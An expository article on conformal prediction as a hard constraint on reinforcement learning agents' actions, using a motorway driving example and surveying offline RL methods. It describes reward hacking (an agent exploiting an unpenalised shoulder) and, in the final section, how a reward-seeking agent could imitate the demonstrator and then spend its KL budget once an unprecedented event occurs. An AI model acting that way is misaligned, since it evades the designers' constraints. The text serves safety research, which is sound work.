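# Conformal prediction sets as hard action constraints for reinforcement learning agents

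## Demonstrators, permitted actions and conformal prediction

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designers who write the reward rarely capture everything they care about, so an agent that searches hard for reward may find actions that nobody wanted. Some remedies keep the agent close to the behaviour of someone the designers already trust. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, can set this limit by turning records of trusted behaviour into a list of permitted actions. It guarantees how often the list will contain what the trusted person would have done.

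Suppose the agent drives a car on a motorway. Several times a second it picks one of six actions: hold speed, ease off, brake hard, move one lane left, move one lane right, or drive on the shoulder. Its reward is the distance covered, minus a large penalty for any collision. The designers forgot to penalise driving on the shoulder, so in a traffic jam the agent gets the most reward by using the empty shoulder to pass the other cars, even though ambulances need that space. The designers could add a penalty for this, but the agent could still exploit any other omission they failed to anticipate.

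A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, where the state is whatever the agent observes about its situation. The demonstrator is the trusted person or policy whose recorded actions define acceptable behaviour, in this case an experienced human driver. The imitator is a model that learns from those recordings to predict the demonstrator's next action. For any state, it outputs six probabilities that add up to one, which estimate how usual each action would be. The agent, not the imitator, does the driving, and it still tries to maximise reward.

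### Forbidding an action and charging for it

A hard constraint forbids an action regardless of its reward. Here the constraint is a permitted set of actions for each state, and every action outside the set has probability zero. If the set in the traffic jam is hold speed, ease off and brake hard, the agent takes whichever of those it expects to earn the most reward, even if using the shoulder would earn more.

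Robotics already uses other kinds of hard constraints. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, put a safety filter between a robot arm and its controller. The filter passes a proposed action if its learned safety value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter with a thermal camera and an ordinary camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed 85% of the time. Both filters enforced the rule equally strictly, so a hard constraint can still fail if the learned safety value is inaccurate.

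A soft constraint makes unusual actions costly and leaves them possible. Designers usually set the cost by comparing the agent's new policy with a reference policy, which could be the imitator's. The likelihood ratio of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy takes the shoulder one time in a hundred in some state, and the new policy takes it one time in five, the ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of that ratio over the actions the new policy takes:

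KL(new ‖ reference) = Σₐ new(a) · log [new(a) / reference(a)]

If the new policy keeps the other five actions in their old proportions, each has a ratio of 0.80/0.99, about 0.81, and the KL divergence is 0.20 × log 20 + 0.80 × log 0.81, or about 0.43 with natural logarithms. A designer can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward or set a limit on it. However, a large enough reward on the shoulder outweighs the penalty, and an agent with a limit can use all of it there.

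Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that a cap on the likelihood ratio of every action also caps the KL divergence. If no ratio exceeds 20, the average logarithm cannot exceed log 20, about 3.0. A cap on the KL divergence does not limit each ratio in the same way, since the policy above has a modest KL divergence of 0.43 but a ratio of 20 for the action that matters. Prinster and colleagues also complain that penalty weights and divergence budgets are not in units anyone cares about. A designer wants to limit how often things go wrong, and has to find the budget that does so by trial and error. In conformal prediction the designer sets an error rate directly, although it matters a good deal which error that rate measures.

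### Building a permitted set

The main text on conformal prediction is *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2022), whose first edition appeared in 2005. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the idea to papers that Vovk and Gammerman wrote with several co-authors in 1998 and 1999. The original version refits the model for every candidate answer, which is too slow for an agent that acts several times a second. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which fits the model only once but requires setting some data aside. The standard practical tutorial is *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

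Applied to the driving agent, the split version goes like this.

1. Divide the recorded driving in two. Train the imitator on one part, then freeze it. The other part is the calibration data: n pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, a), a number that grows as action a looks more unusual to the imitator in state x. One minus the imitator's probability for the action will do. Compute the score of each calibration pair.
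3. Choose a miscoverage level α, the highest acceptable probability that the set misses the demonstrator's action. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. In a new state x, admit every action whose score s(x, a) is at most q.

Coverage is the probability that the permitted set contains the demonstrator's action. The recipe guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α.

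With 99 calibration pairs and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score and the agent may take any action that scores no higher. With nine pairs and α = 0.05, k is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite and every action is permitted. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration pairs. The guarantee still holds, because a set of all actions always contains the demonstrator's action, but it no longer constrains the agent. The method needs at least 19 calibration pairs to exclude any action at a 5% error rate, and at least 99 at a 1% rate.

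The same rule can be written in terms of a conformal p-value for each action. This p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the action's score, all divided by n + 1. The permitted set contains the actions whose p-value exceeds α. If only two of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the shoulder's, its p-value is 3/100, so the shoulder is excluded at α = 0.1 and permitted at α = 0.02. A designer who lowers α so that the set misses the demonstrator's action less often can only add actions to the set.

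### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes exchangeability. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives a plain definition: a list of random quantities is exchangeable if, for any collection of values, every ordering is equally likely. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

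Take the n calibration pairs and add one more, made up of a new state and the action the demonstrator would take there. Assume that these n + 1 pairs are exchangeable. Since the designers froze the imitator beforehand, one fixed formula produces all n + 1 scores, and the scores are exchangeable too. Leave ties aside for a moment. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, and each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The permitted set contains the demonstrator's action exactly when the new score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. That is the same as the new score ranking among the k smallest of all n + 1. Hence, for k no larger than n,

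coverage = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only increase coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method meets its guarantee without much excess coverage. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) presents most of conformal prediction, and the older statistical tests based on ranks, as consequences of a few basic facts of this kind.

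The guarantee fails without the "n + 1". With 100 calibration pairs and a 90% coverage target, using n alone would select the 90th smallest score. But the new score brings the total to 101, so that threshold covers only 90/101, or 89.1%. With n + 1, the formula selects the 91st smallest score, which covers 90.1%.

Freezing the imitator matters more. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that designers cannot reuse the training data for calibration because a model fits the cases it learned from too well, which makes their scores and the threshold too low. A subtler mistake is to train two imitators and keep whichever does better on the calibration data. The choice then depends on the calibration pairs but not on the new pair, so the n + 1 scores no longer come from a formula that treats all the pairs alike, and the guarantee no longer holds.

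### What the average conceals

The probability in the guarantee is taken over both the calibration sample and the new case, but a design team draws one calibration sample and uses the one threshold computed from it. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how the resulting coverage varies from sample to sample, crediting the result to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If the pairs are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores have no ties, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

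A team that asks for 90% coverage will often get 87% or 93% without knowing which. Under the Beta(90, 10) distribution for 99 calibration pairs, coverage falls below 90% for 46% of calibration samples and below 85% for about 6%. More data narrows the spread. With 1,000 pairs, coverage typically lands between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about that many. A team with only 99 pairs can instead raise the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 94th. Coverage then reaches at least 90% for about 94% of calibration samples, but the set permits more actions.

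Even with a well-calibrated threshold, the 90% probability applies to the procedure before anyone has seen the data, not to each set it produces, as Shafer and Vovk stress. They point out that a valid 95% procedure can produce a set that contains every option, which is certain to be right, or an empty set, which is certain to be wrong. A driving agent has to act even when the set is empty, so its designers need a fallback, such as always admitting the imitator's most probable action. Adding actions never lowers coverage, so the guarantee still holds.

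Averaging over states is the more serious problem. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over states and calibration samples, and it may fail badly in particular states. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B, and prediction sets that always cover in A and never in B. Overall coverage is still 90%. If A were open road and B were roadworks, the permitted set could exclude the right action at all roadworks. Vovk gives a milder example, a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and observes that both groups might object to the 5% figure.

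Vovk proved that no method can usefully guarantee coverage of 1 − α in each state separately, for all distributions, when any exact state has probability zero of recurring, as is roughly true of camera images. A method with this guarantee would have to include every action, however unsuitable, with probability at least 1 − α in almost every such state. With six actions and α = 0.1, the average set would hold at least 5.4 of them. Designers can guarantee coverage within a few broad categories instead. For example, they can sort the calibration pairs into open road, junctions and roadworks, and compute a separate threshold for each. Each category then needs enough data of its own, because at α = 0.05 a threshold computed from 18 pairs excludes no actions.

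### Two ways to score an action

The guarantee holds for any score fixed in advance, but the choice of score determines which actions the set includes and in which states it omits the demonstrator's action. Two scores are common when there are finitely many actions. The table gives made-up imitator outputs for two states. The running total in each row is the sum of the probabilities from the most probable action down to that row's action.

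| Action | Quiet road: probability | Quiet road: running total | Merging traffic: probability | Merging traffic: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ease off | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Move left | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Move right | 0.015 | 0.990 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Brake hard | 0.007 | 0.997 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Shoulder | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

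The probability score is one minus the imitator's probability for the action. If calibration produces a threshold of 0.90, the permitted set in every state contains the actions with a probability of at least 0.10. On the quiet road, the set contains only holding speed, while in merging traffic it contains easing off, moving right and holding speed.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover too seldom in hard cases and too often in easy ones. In the table, if the imitator's probabilities are accurate, the set on the quiet road contains the demonstrator's action 90% of the time, while the set in merging traffic contains it only 80% of the time (0.34 + 0.26 + 0.20). When a good driver might reasonably do several different things, each has a modest probability, and some fall below the threshold.

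The cumulative score is the running total. The method built on it is called adaptive prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) applies it to predicting the next word fragment in a text and credits it to a 2020 paper by Romano and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.96, the quiet-road set contains "hold speed" and "ease off", and the merging-traffic set contains everything except the shoulder. If the probabilities are accurate, both sets now contain the demonstrator's action 95% of the time. The sets grow where the demonstrator's behaviour is hard to predict, which is what most users want. No theorem guarantees this improvement, which depends on the imitator's probabilities being roughly right in each state.

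The cumulative score can produce an empty set when the imitator is nearly certain. The most probable action's score is its own probability, so if the imitator gives holding speed a probability of 0.98, even that action exceeds the threshold of 0.96. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by also admitting the first action in the ranking that brings the running total up to or past the threshold. In merging traffic, that action is taking the shoulder. Admitting the extra action does not reduce coverage, which measures only whether the set includes the demonstrator's action, regardless of what else it includes.

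### What "distribution-free" still assumes

Conformal prediction is called distribution-free because its guarantee does not assume a formula for how the demonstrator's actions arise, such as a bell curve or a smooth dependence on the state. The guarantee also does not require a good imitator or a large sample. A bad imitator makes the sets less informative but does not reduce coverage. If the scores were pure noise, each of the six actions would enter the set about 90% of the time at α = 0.1, regardless of the traffic. The set would be useless, even though it would contain the demonstrator's action at the promised rate.

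The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so it can also be used to check reported results. Angelopoulos and Bates advise practitioners to suspect an implementation error when measured coverage differs from the target by more than chance would explain. Kotla and Kotla set a coverage target of 90% and tried several temperatures, a setting that sharpens or flattens a language model's probabilities. At the lowest temperature they measured 72.3% coverage, which they attribute to too much probability on the top option. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a threshold recomputed for the sharpened scores would have restored coverage, and with 3,000 calibration cases and 2,000 test cases, chance accounts for a deviation of only about one point. More likely, they reused a threshold from another temperature or mishandled ties.

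The remaining assumption, exchangeability, is demanding for a driving agent. If all 99 calibration cases come from a recording of one journey, they share a road, a driver's mood and the weather. A moment from the next day's journey shares none of these, so swapping it with one of the 99 would change the joint probabilities. The effective sample size is therefore closer to one than to 99. Taking one random moment from each of 99 separate journeys would come much closer to exchangeability, provided that the roads, season and demonstrator stay the same in use. Even then, the new state has to come from the demonstrator's kind of driving, and once the agent is driving, its own actions affect which states it encounters.

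## The case for a hard set of permitted actions

A permitted set rules actions out, but the agent still has to learn which of the remaining actions earns the most reward. A common method is Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will collect if it takes a now and chooses as well as it can afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. After the agent takes a, receives reward r and reaches a new state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

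r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over every action a′ in s′. Under the hard-set proposal it runs only over the permitted ones.

### The full algorithm

1. Train the imitator and freeze it.
2. Calibrate the threshold q at the chosen miscoverage level α, as before. Write C(s) for the resulting permitted set in state s.
3. If C(s) is empty, put a fallback action in it.
4. Give every action outside C(s) probability zero, both in use and while the agent explores during training. Inside C(s), take the action with the highest Q-value.
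5. In each update, move Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′ in C(s′) only.

Without step 5, the agent's value estimates include actions it can never take. Suppose the driving agent nears a junction. Moving right leads to a clear road and is worth 15. Holding speed earns 1 now and leads into a traffic jam, where holding speed is worth 10 and driving on the shoulder is worth 30 but forbidden. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary target for holding speed at the junction is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, so the agent enters the jam. The masked target excludes the shoulder and is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the agent moves right. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of agents with formally verified limits, describes the same restricted update for deep Q-networks, which estimate Q with a neural network.

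The meaning of an empty set depends on the score. With one minus the imitator's probability, the set is empty when no action is probable enough, for instance when all six actions get about 0.17 and the cutoff is 0.2. Taking the imitator's top choice is then close to picking at random, so a fixed cautious action, such as easing off, or a handover to a person is a better fallback. With the cumulative score, the set is empty when the imitator gives one action nearly all the probability, and that action is a good fallback. Step 5 needs the same fallback, because a maximum over an empty set has no value.

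### What its supporters can claim

The main attraction of a hard set is that the agent cannot take a forbidden action, however large the reward. Penalties can only approach this guarantee. In *VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, an agent that picks a move outside the allowed list takes a fixed penalty and the game ends. The best policy gives such moves zero probability only as the penalty goes to infinity. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) also argues that agents have trouble learning which actions are allowed when a single number combines that fixed information with noisy rewards.

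Mistakes in the reward or the Q-values also cannot widen the set of permitted actions beyond the boundary the designer chose, because neither the imitator nor the threshold depends on the reward.

A hard set is also tuned by an error rate, α, which has the same meaning in every task, while the effect of a penalty weight can vary widely. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lowers its value estimates by a weight κ times the disagreement among several value networks. In single training runs on simulated robots, raising κ from 0 to 1 lowered the score by about 5 points on a walking task (82.5 to 77.4) and about 44 on a hopping task (58.1 to 13.7). Setting α to 0.1 would give a 90% coverage guarantee in both tasks, but the loss of reward could still differ, so a designer may still end up trying several values.

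Finally, because coverage does not depend on the imitator's quality, a team can replace a small network with a large one, recalibrate, and keep the same guarantee. The resulting set should also be more informative.

### The precedent: agents that learn from logged data

Most of this algorithm is already standard in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and cannot try out actions itself. In that field, whoever or whatever produced the record is called the behaviour policy. It has the same role as the demonstrator here, but it does not have to be trusted.

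An offline agent's Q-value for an action missing from the record is a guess. The maximum in the target selects the highest guess, which is often the most inflated one, and each update passes the error back to earlier states. An agent that could act would soon discover the error by trying the action. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem extrapolation error. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same data from a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The copy that collected the data learned well, but the copy that trained only on the recorded data did much worse in every trial. When they trained the offline agent on a million steps of expert behaviour, it quickly began choosing actions the expert never took, because it overestimated their value.

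Their remedy was batch-constrained Q-learning, which limits the maximum to actions that the record contains for that state:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over a′ such that (s′, a′) is in the record

They proved that this finds the best policy the record can support, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that each action has one fixed outcome in a given state, and that the record includes an action taken from every state it leads to, unless the task ends there.

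Camera images and joint angles never repeat exactly, so the practical version, BCQ, replaces the lookup with a model of the recorded actions. The model proposes several likely actions, a second network can adjust each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task Fujimoto and colleagues tried, though plain imitation did better on the expert data.

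With a short list of actions, the model can output a probability for each. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used this for a simpler version that admits an action if

G(a | s) / maxₐ′ G(a′ | s) > τ

where G is the imitator's probability and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the agent does ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it copies the imitator's top choice. The same mask applies when the agent acts and when it updates. Apart from calibration, this is the hard-set algorithm.

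Fujimoto and colleagues set τ to 0.3 by hand and tested discrete BCQ on nine Atari games, with 10 million recorded steps for each. It beat every other method in all nine, but on most games it only matched the behaviour policy with its random exploratory moves removed. They describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to real improvement. A designer who prioritises safety might accept little improvement in exchange for that robustness.

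Other teams adopted the idea. *d3rlpy* (2021), an offline learning library, used the same 0.3 threshold in its Atari benchmarks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BCRLSP*, applied discrete BCQ to daily cash bonuses in one of Alibaba's shopping apps, because departing far from past practice could be expensive. In medicine, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) considers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis and steers the agent away from treatments that clinicians never or rarely gave.

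BCQ restricts actions for a different reason. Fujimoto and colleagues assume that the reward is right but the value estimates may be wrong, so their constraint would rightly disappear with unlimited data on every action. The motorway agent's constraint has to hold even when the agent knows exactly how much reward it would earn by driving on the shoulder. The Atari behaviour policy is also not a model of good conduct, since it acted at random 20% of the time in four out of five episodes. The method of masking actions still carries over, and a mask that keeps the agent near trusted behaviour also keeps it where its value estimates are most reliable.

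### Density, support and neighbourhood constraints

Researchers have since disagreed about what "close to the record" should mean. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) sort the definitions into four kinds in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

A density constraint limits a divergence, such as KL divergence, between the new policy and the behaviour policy. A support constraint allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a cutoff, no matter by how much. A sample constraint allows only recorded actions. A neighbourhood constraint allows actions within some distance of a recorded one. The hard-set proposal uses a support constraint with a calibrated cutoff.

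Density constraints are usually criticised for making the agent imitate the behaviour policy's poor choices. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid in which the behaviour policy takes the right step less often the closer it gets to the goal. An agent under a density constraint did the same. A support constraint would let the agent take the right step every time, as long as the behaviour policy's probability for that step stayed above the cutoff.

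Mao and colleagues support the complaint with a theorem. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the new policy's total reward can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in one step. The theorem is weaker evidence than the grid because this bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 it is 20,000·R·√ε, but no policy can collect more than 100·R in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000025.

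Mao and colleagues compared methods of all four kinds on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table shows each method's average scores on 15 datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, and on six in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Constraint | Method | Locomotion | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | TD3+BC | 67.5 | 20.0 |
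| Density | CQL | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Sample | IQL | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| Support | BEAR | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| Support | BCQ | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| Support | SPOT | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Neighbourhood | ANQ | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The neighbourhood method leads, but support constraints rank both second and last on locomotion, so the kind of constraint seems to matter less than how well it is implemented. Gao and colleagues report a further gain for support constraints, averaging 90.9 on nine locomotion datasets against 85.9 for SPOT, and attribute part of the gain to a better model of the behaviour policy. D4RL scores agents on the reward they trained for, so a high score shows that a constraint leaves room for improvement but not what the agent would do with a faulty reward.

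The winner, ANQ, has a drawback for that purpose because it searches more widely around recorded actions that earn less than the alternatives. If the reward is right, this helps the agent improve on poor data. But a driver who waits patiently in a jam earns little under a reward for distance, so ANQ could search most widely around the behaviour the designers wanted to keep.

Many of these constraints are also softer than their names suggest. Gao and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for actions outside the support, and ANQ penalises distance from the recorded data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) represents imitation, density and support constraints as settings of a single parameter, which its algorithm adjusts during training. It limits how unusual the agent's actions are on average, rather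 than imposing a separate hard constraint for each state, because there could be infinitely many states.

A constraint on the average lets the agent offset a very unusual action in one state with very ordinary ones elsewhere. The objection to constraining each state separately has little force when the list of actions is short, because the mask has to be computed only in the states the agent meets or trains on. At the dial's density setting, the best policy multiplies each action's behaviour probability by an exponential of its Q-value, so an action with a 1% behaviour probability reaches 60% once its Q-value exceeds the others by five times the method's temperature setting.

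*Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles et al., 2024) shows that a hard limit is practical for continuous actions such as steering angles. The model compresses each action into a short code and predicts a mean and standard deviation for that code in each state. The policy can only output codes within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean.

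### What calibration would replace

In each of these methods the designer has to pick at least one number by trial and error.

| Method | An action passes if | Set by hand | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimoto and colleagues, discrete BCQ | its probability exceeds τ times the top action's | τ | mask |
| Gao and colleagues | its log-probability exceeds a cutoff | cutoff and penalty size | penalty |
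| Alles and colleagues | its code lies within m standard deviations of the mean | m | form of the policy |
| Mao and colleagues | it lies near a recorded action | penalty weight and sensitivity to reward | penalty |
| Conformal set | its score is at most q | α | mask |

The change to discrete BCQ takes a few lines of code. The nonconformity score is one minus the action's relative probability, which is its probability divided by the top action's. The calibration data determine the score threshold q, and the agent may take any action whose relative probability is at least τ = 1 − q. The top action always scores zero, so the set is never empty.

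In the merging traffic from the earlier table, τ = 0.3 gives a cutoff of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, so easing off, moving right and holding speed pass. Both here and on the quiet road, the sets match those from the probability score with a threshold of 0.90, so they again cover 80% and 90%. Overall coverage depends on the mix of roads and can't be determined from τ alone.

Calibrating with 99 pairs and α = 0.1 sets the threshold at the tenth-smallest relative probability among the demonstrator's recorded actions. If that is 0.20, the cutoff in merging traffic falls to 0.068, and moving left (0.08) and braking hard (0.07) join the set. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-smallest. If that is 0.12, the cutoff falls to about 0.041, and the shoulder (0.05) joins the set too. Calibration can therefore loosen a mask as well as tighten it, and raising coverage may admit an unwanted action.

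The same calibration step would work for other methods. Alles and colleagues could measure how many standard deviations each held-out action's code lies from the mean, rank the results, and choose m from the list. Gao and colleagues could calibrate their cutoff, which they found admits actions with unreliable Q-values when it is too wide and excludes good actions when it is too narrow. Calibration would express one side of that trade-off as a percentage, though it wouldn't settle the trade-off. They would still have to set the size of their penalty by trial and error.

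For continuous actions, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) develops three masks that confine an agent to a given region, and notes that obtaining a suitable region can be a major challenge. A conformal set could supply one, but the masks need a convex region, with no gaps or dents. A driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right produces two separate regions, and the smallest convex region around both includes driving straight into the obstacle.

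### Which parts exist

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to mask a reinforcement learning agent's actions with a conformal set over a demonstrator's actions. Discrete BCQ trains an imitator, uses it to mask actions, and restricts the learning update to the actions that remain, but it lacks conformal calibration. Other related methods each share a different part of this approach.

Some methods mask actions without calibrating the mask. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) lowers the probability of any action a teacher does not recommend, then gradually removes this restriction during training. The teacher therefore helps the agent early in training but sets no lasting limit on its actions.

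Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, restricted people instead of an agent. In a wildfire game with 1,600 participants, players could choose only actions that an AI agent rated close to its best option. They scored about 30% higher than players without help and over 2% higher than the AI alone. This is encouraging for hard sets in general. But these sets were built from estimates of reward, and an algorithm tuned their width to maximise reward, so they offer no protection when the reward is wrong.

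Other work uses conformal prediction for purposes other than building a set of permitted actions. Upadhyay uses split conformal prediction to put value uncertainty on a common scale across tasks. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a learner should ask the expert for another demonstration. *CAMMARL* (2023) gives agents conformal sets that predict what other agents will do, but leaves them free to take any action. Prinster and colleagues calibrate how far the whole policy may shift.

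The closest conformal method is KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023). A language model proposes up to four next steps for a robot, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and the system adds a "none of these" option. KnowNo sets the threshold for keeping an option using about 400 scenarios in which people labelled the correct step. It then tightens the threshold so that the guaranteed coverage holds for 99% of the calibration sets that could have been drawn, rather than only on average across them. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose, whereas the hard-set agent would take the one with the highest predicted reward.

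## The case for pessimistic imitation and asking for help

KnowNo asks a person for help when several next steps look plausible. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) want an agent to ask for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. They start from a soft constraint common for language models, in which a model is trained to predict human text and then trained further to earn reward, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original predictor. They summarise this rule as "don't do anything I wouldn't do". It lets the agent exploit anything the predictor hasn't ruled out, and they argue that it fails even when the predictor reasons as well as possible. They would replace it with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which limits the agent to actions that every plausible model of the demonstrator allows.

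### Why a KL budget fails

Training an imitator makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, and constraining the agent makes KL(agent ‖ imitator) small. Together these don't guarantee that KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) is small, which is what the designers want. Suppose the demonstrator never drives on the shoulder in some state, the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is log(1/0.99), about 0.01, and KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero. But KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) is infinite, because the agent drives on the shoulder 1% of the time in that state and the demonstrator never does.

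That agent uses the shoulder only one time in a hundred. A reward-seeking agent can do far worse if the imitator is Bayesian. A Bayesian imitator holds many candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight called its prior. After each recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by these updated weights, which are called posterior weights.

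Suppose two models remain. In one, with weight 0.999, the driver never uses the shoulder. In the other, with weight 0.001, the driver always uses it in snow. The recordings contain no snow, so they fit both models equally well. In the first snowstorm the imitator gives the shoulder a probability of 0.001, and an agent that takes it uses up log 1000, or 6.9 nats, of its KL budget. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) But the imitator's next prediction is based on the whole history, including what the agent just did. A driver who never uses the shoulder couldn't have done that, so the second model now has all the weight, and the imitator predicts the shoulder with certainty in snow. Later uses therefore add nothing to the KL divergence, whereas a hundred uses would have added up to 691 nats if the probability had stayed at 0.001 each time.

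Freezing the imitator's parameters doesn't prevent this if the imitator reads the history as input, as a language model does.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. Its models are all the computer programs that output predictions. A program ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler programs start with more weight. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for careful and open-minded prediction. The proof uses two terms. The complexity K of anything is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An event is unprecedented if it has not happened before in the agent's history, like the first snow.

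1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until an event E first occurs, and from then on follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The variant is longer by at most Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits. Here U is the reward to maximise, u is a number that tells the program how much reward to look for, and d is a small constant for the search code. The variant's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
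3. Until E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E occurs, the variants of all the programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the posterior weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
5. The log likelihood ratio is then at most Δ bits for everything the agent does afterwards, and so is the KL divergence.

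If Δ is 20 bits, the agent needs a budget of 13.9 nats for all its remaining actions, which averages 0.000014 nats per action if there are a million of them. The agent can also imitate the demonstrator and save its budget until E occurs. The bound does not depend on whether the demonstrator has good character.

It is harder to judge how large Δ would be in practice. The reward can be simple to describe, since it may be just the sum of a signal, but u depends on the imitator's probability for the whole history and is hard to interpret. The theorem also shows only that a near-optimal policy exists within the budget, and does not show that ordinary training would find it. The danger comes from the search for reward, and Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would be an extinction risk by itself in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

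More training data helps little. It makes some events familiar, so the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex, and a designer could then allow a slightly larger budget. But Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log log log t. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T", which are always unprecedented when they first become true. Some enormous values of T, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, so these events can be simple even late in training.

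This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proposition doesn't limit how long the wait can be, and the next easily described step may come long after the agent has stopped operating. Experience with self-driving cars gives a better reason to expect a simple novelty soon. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

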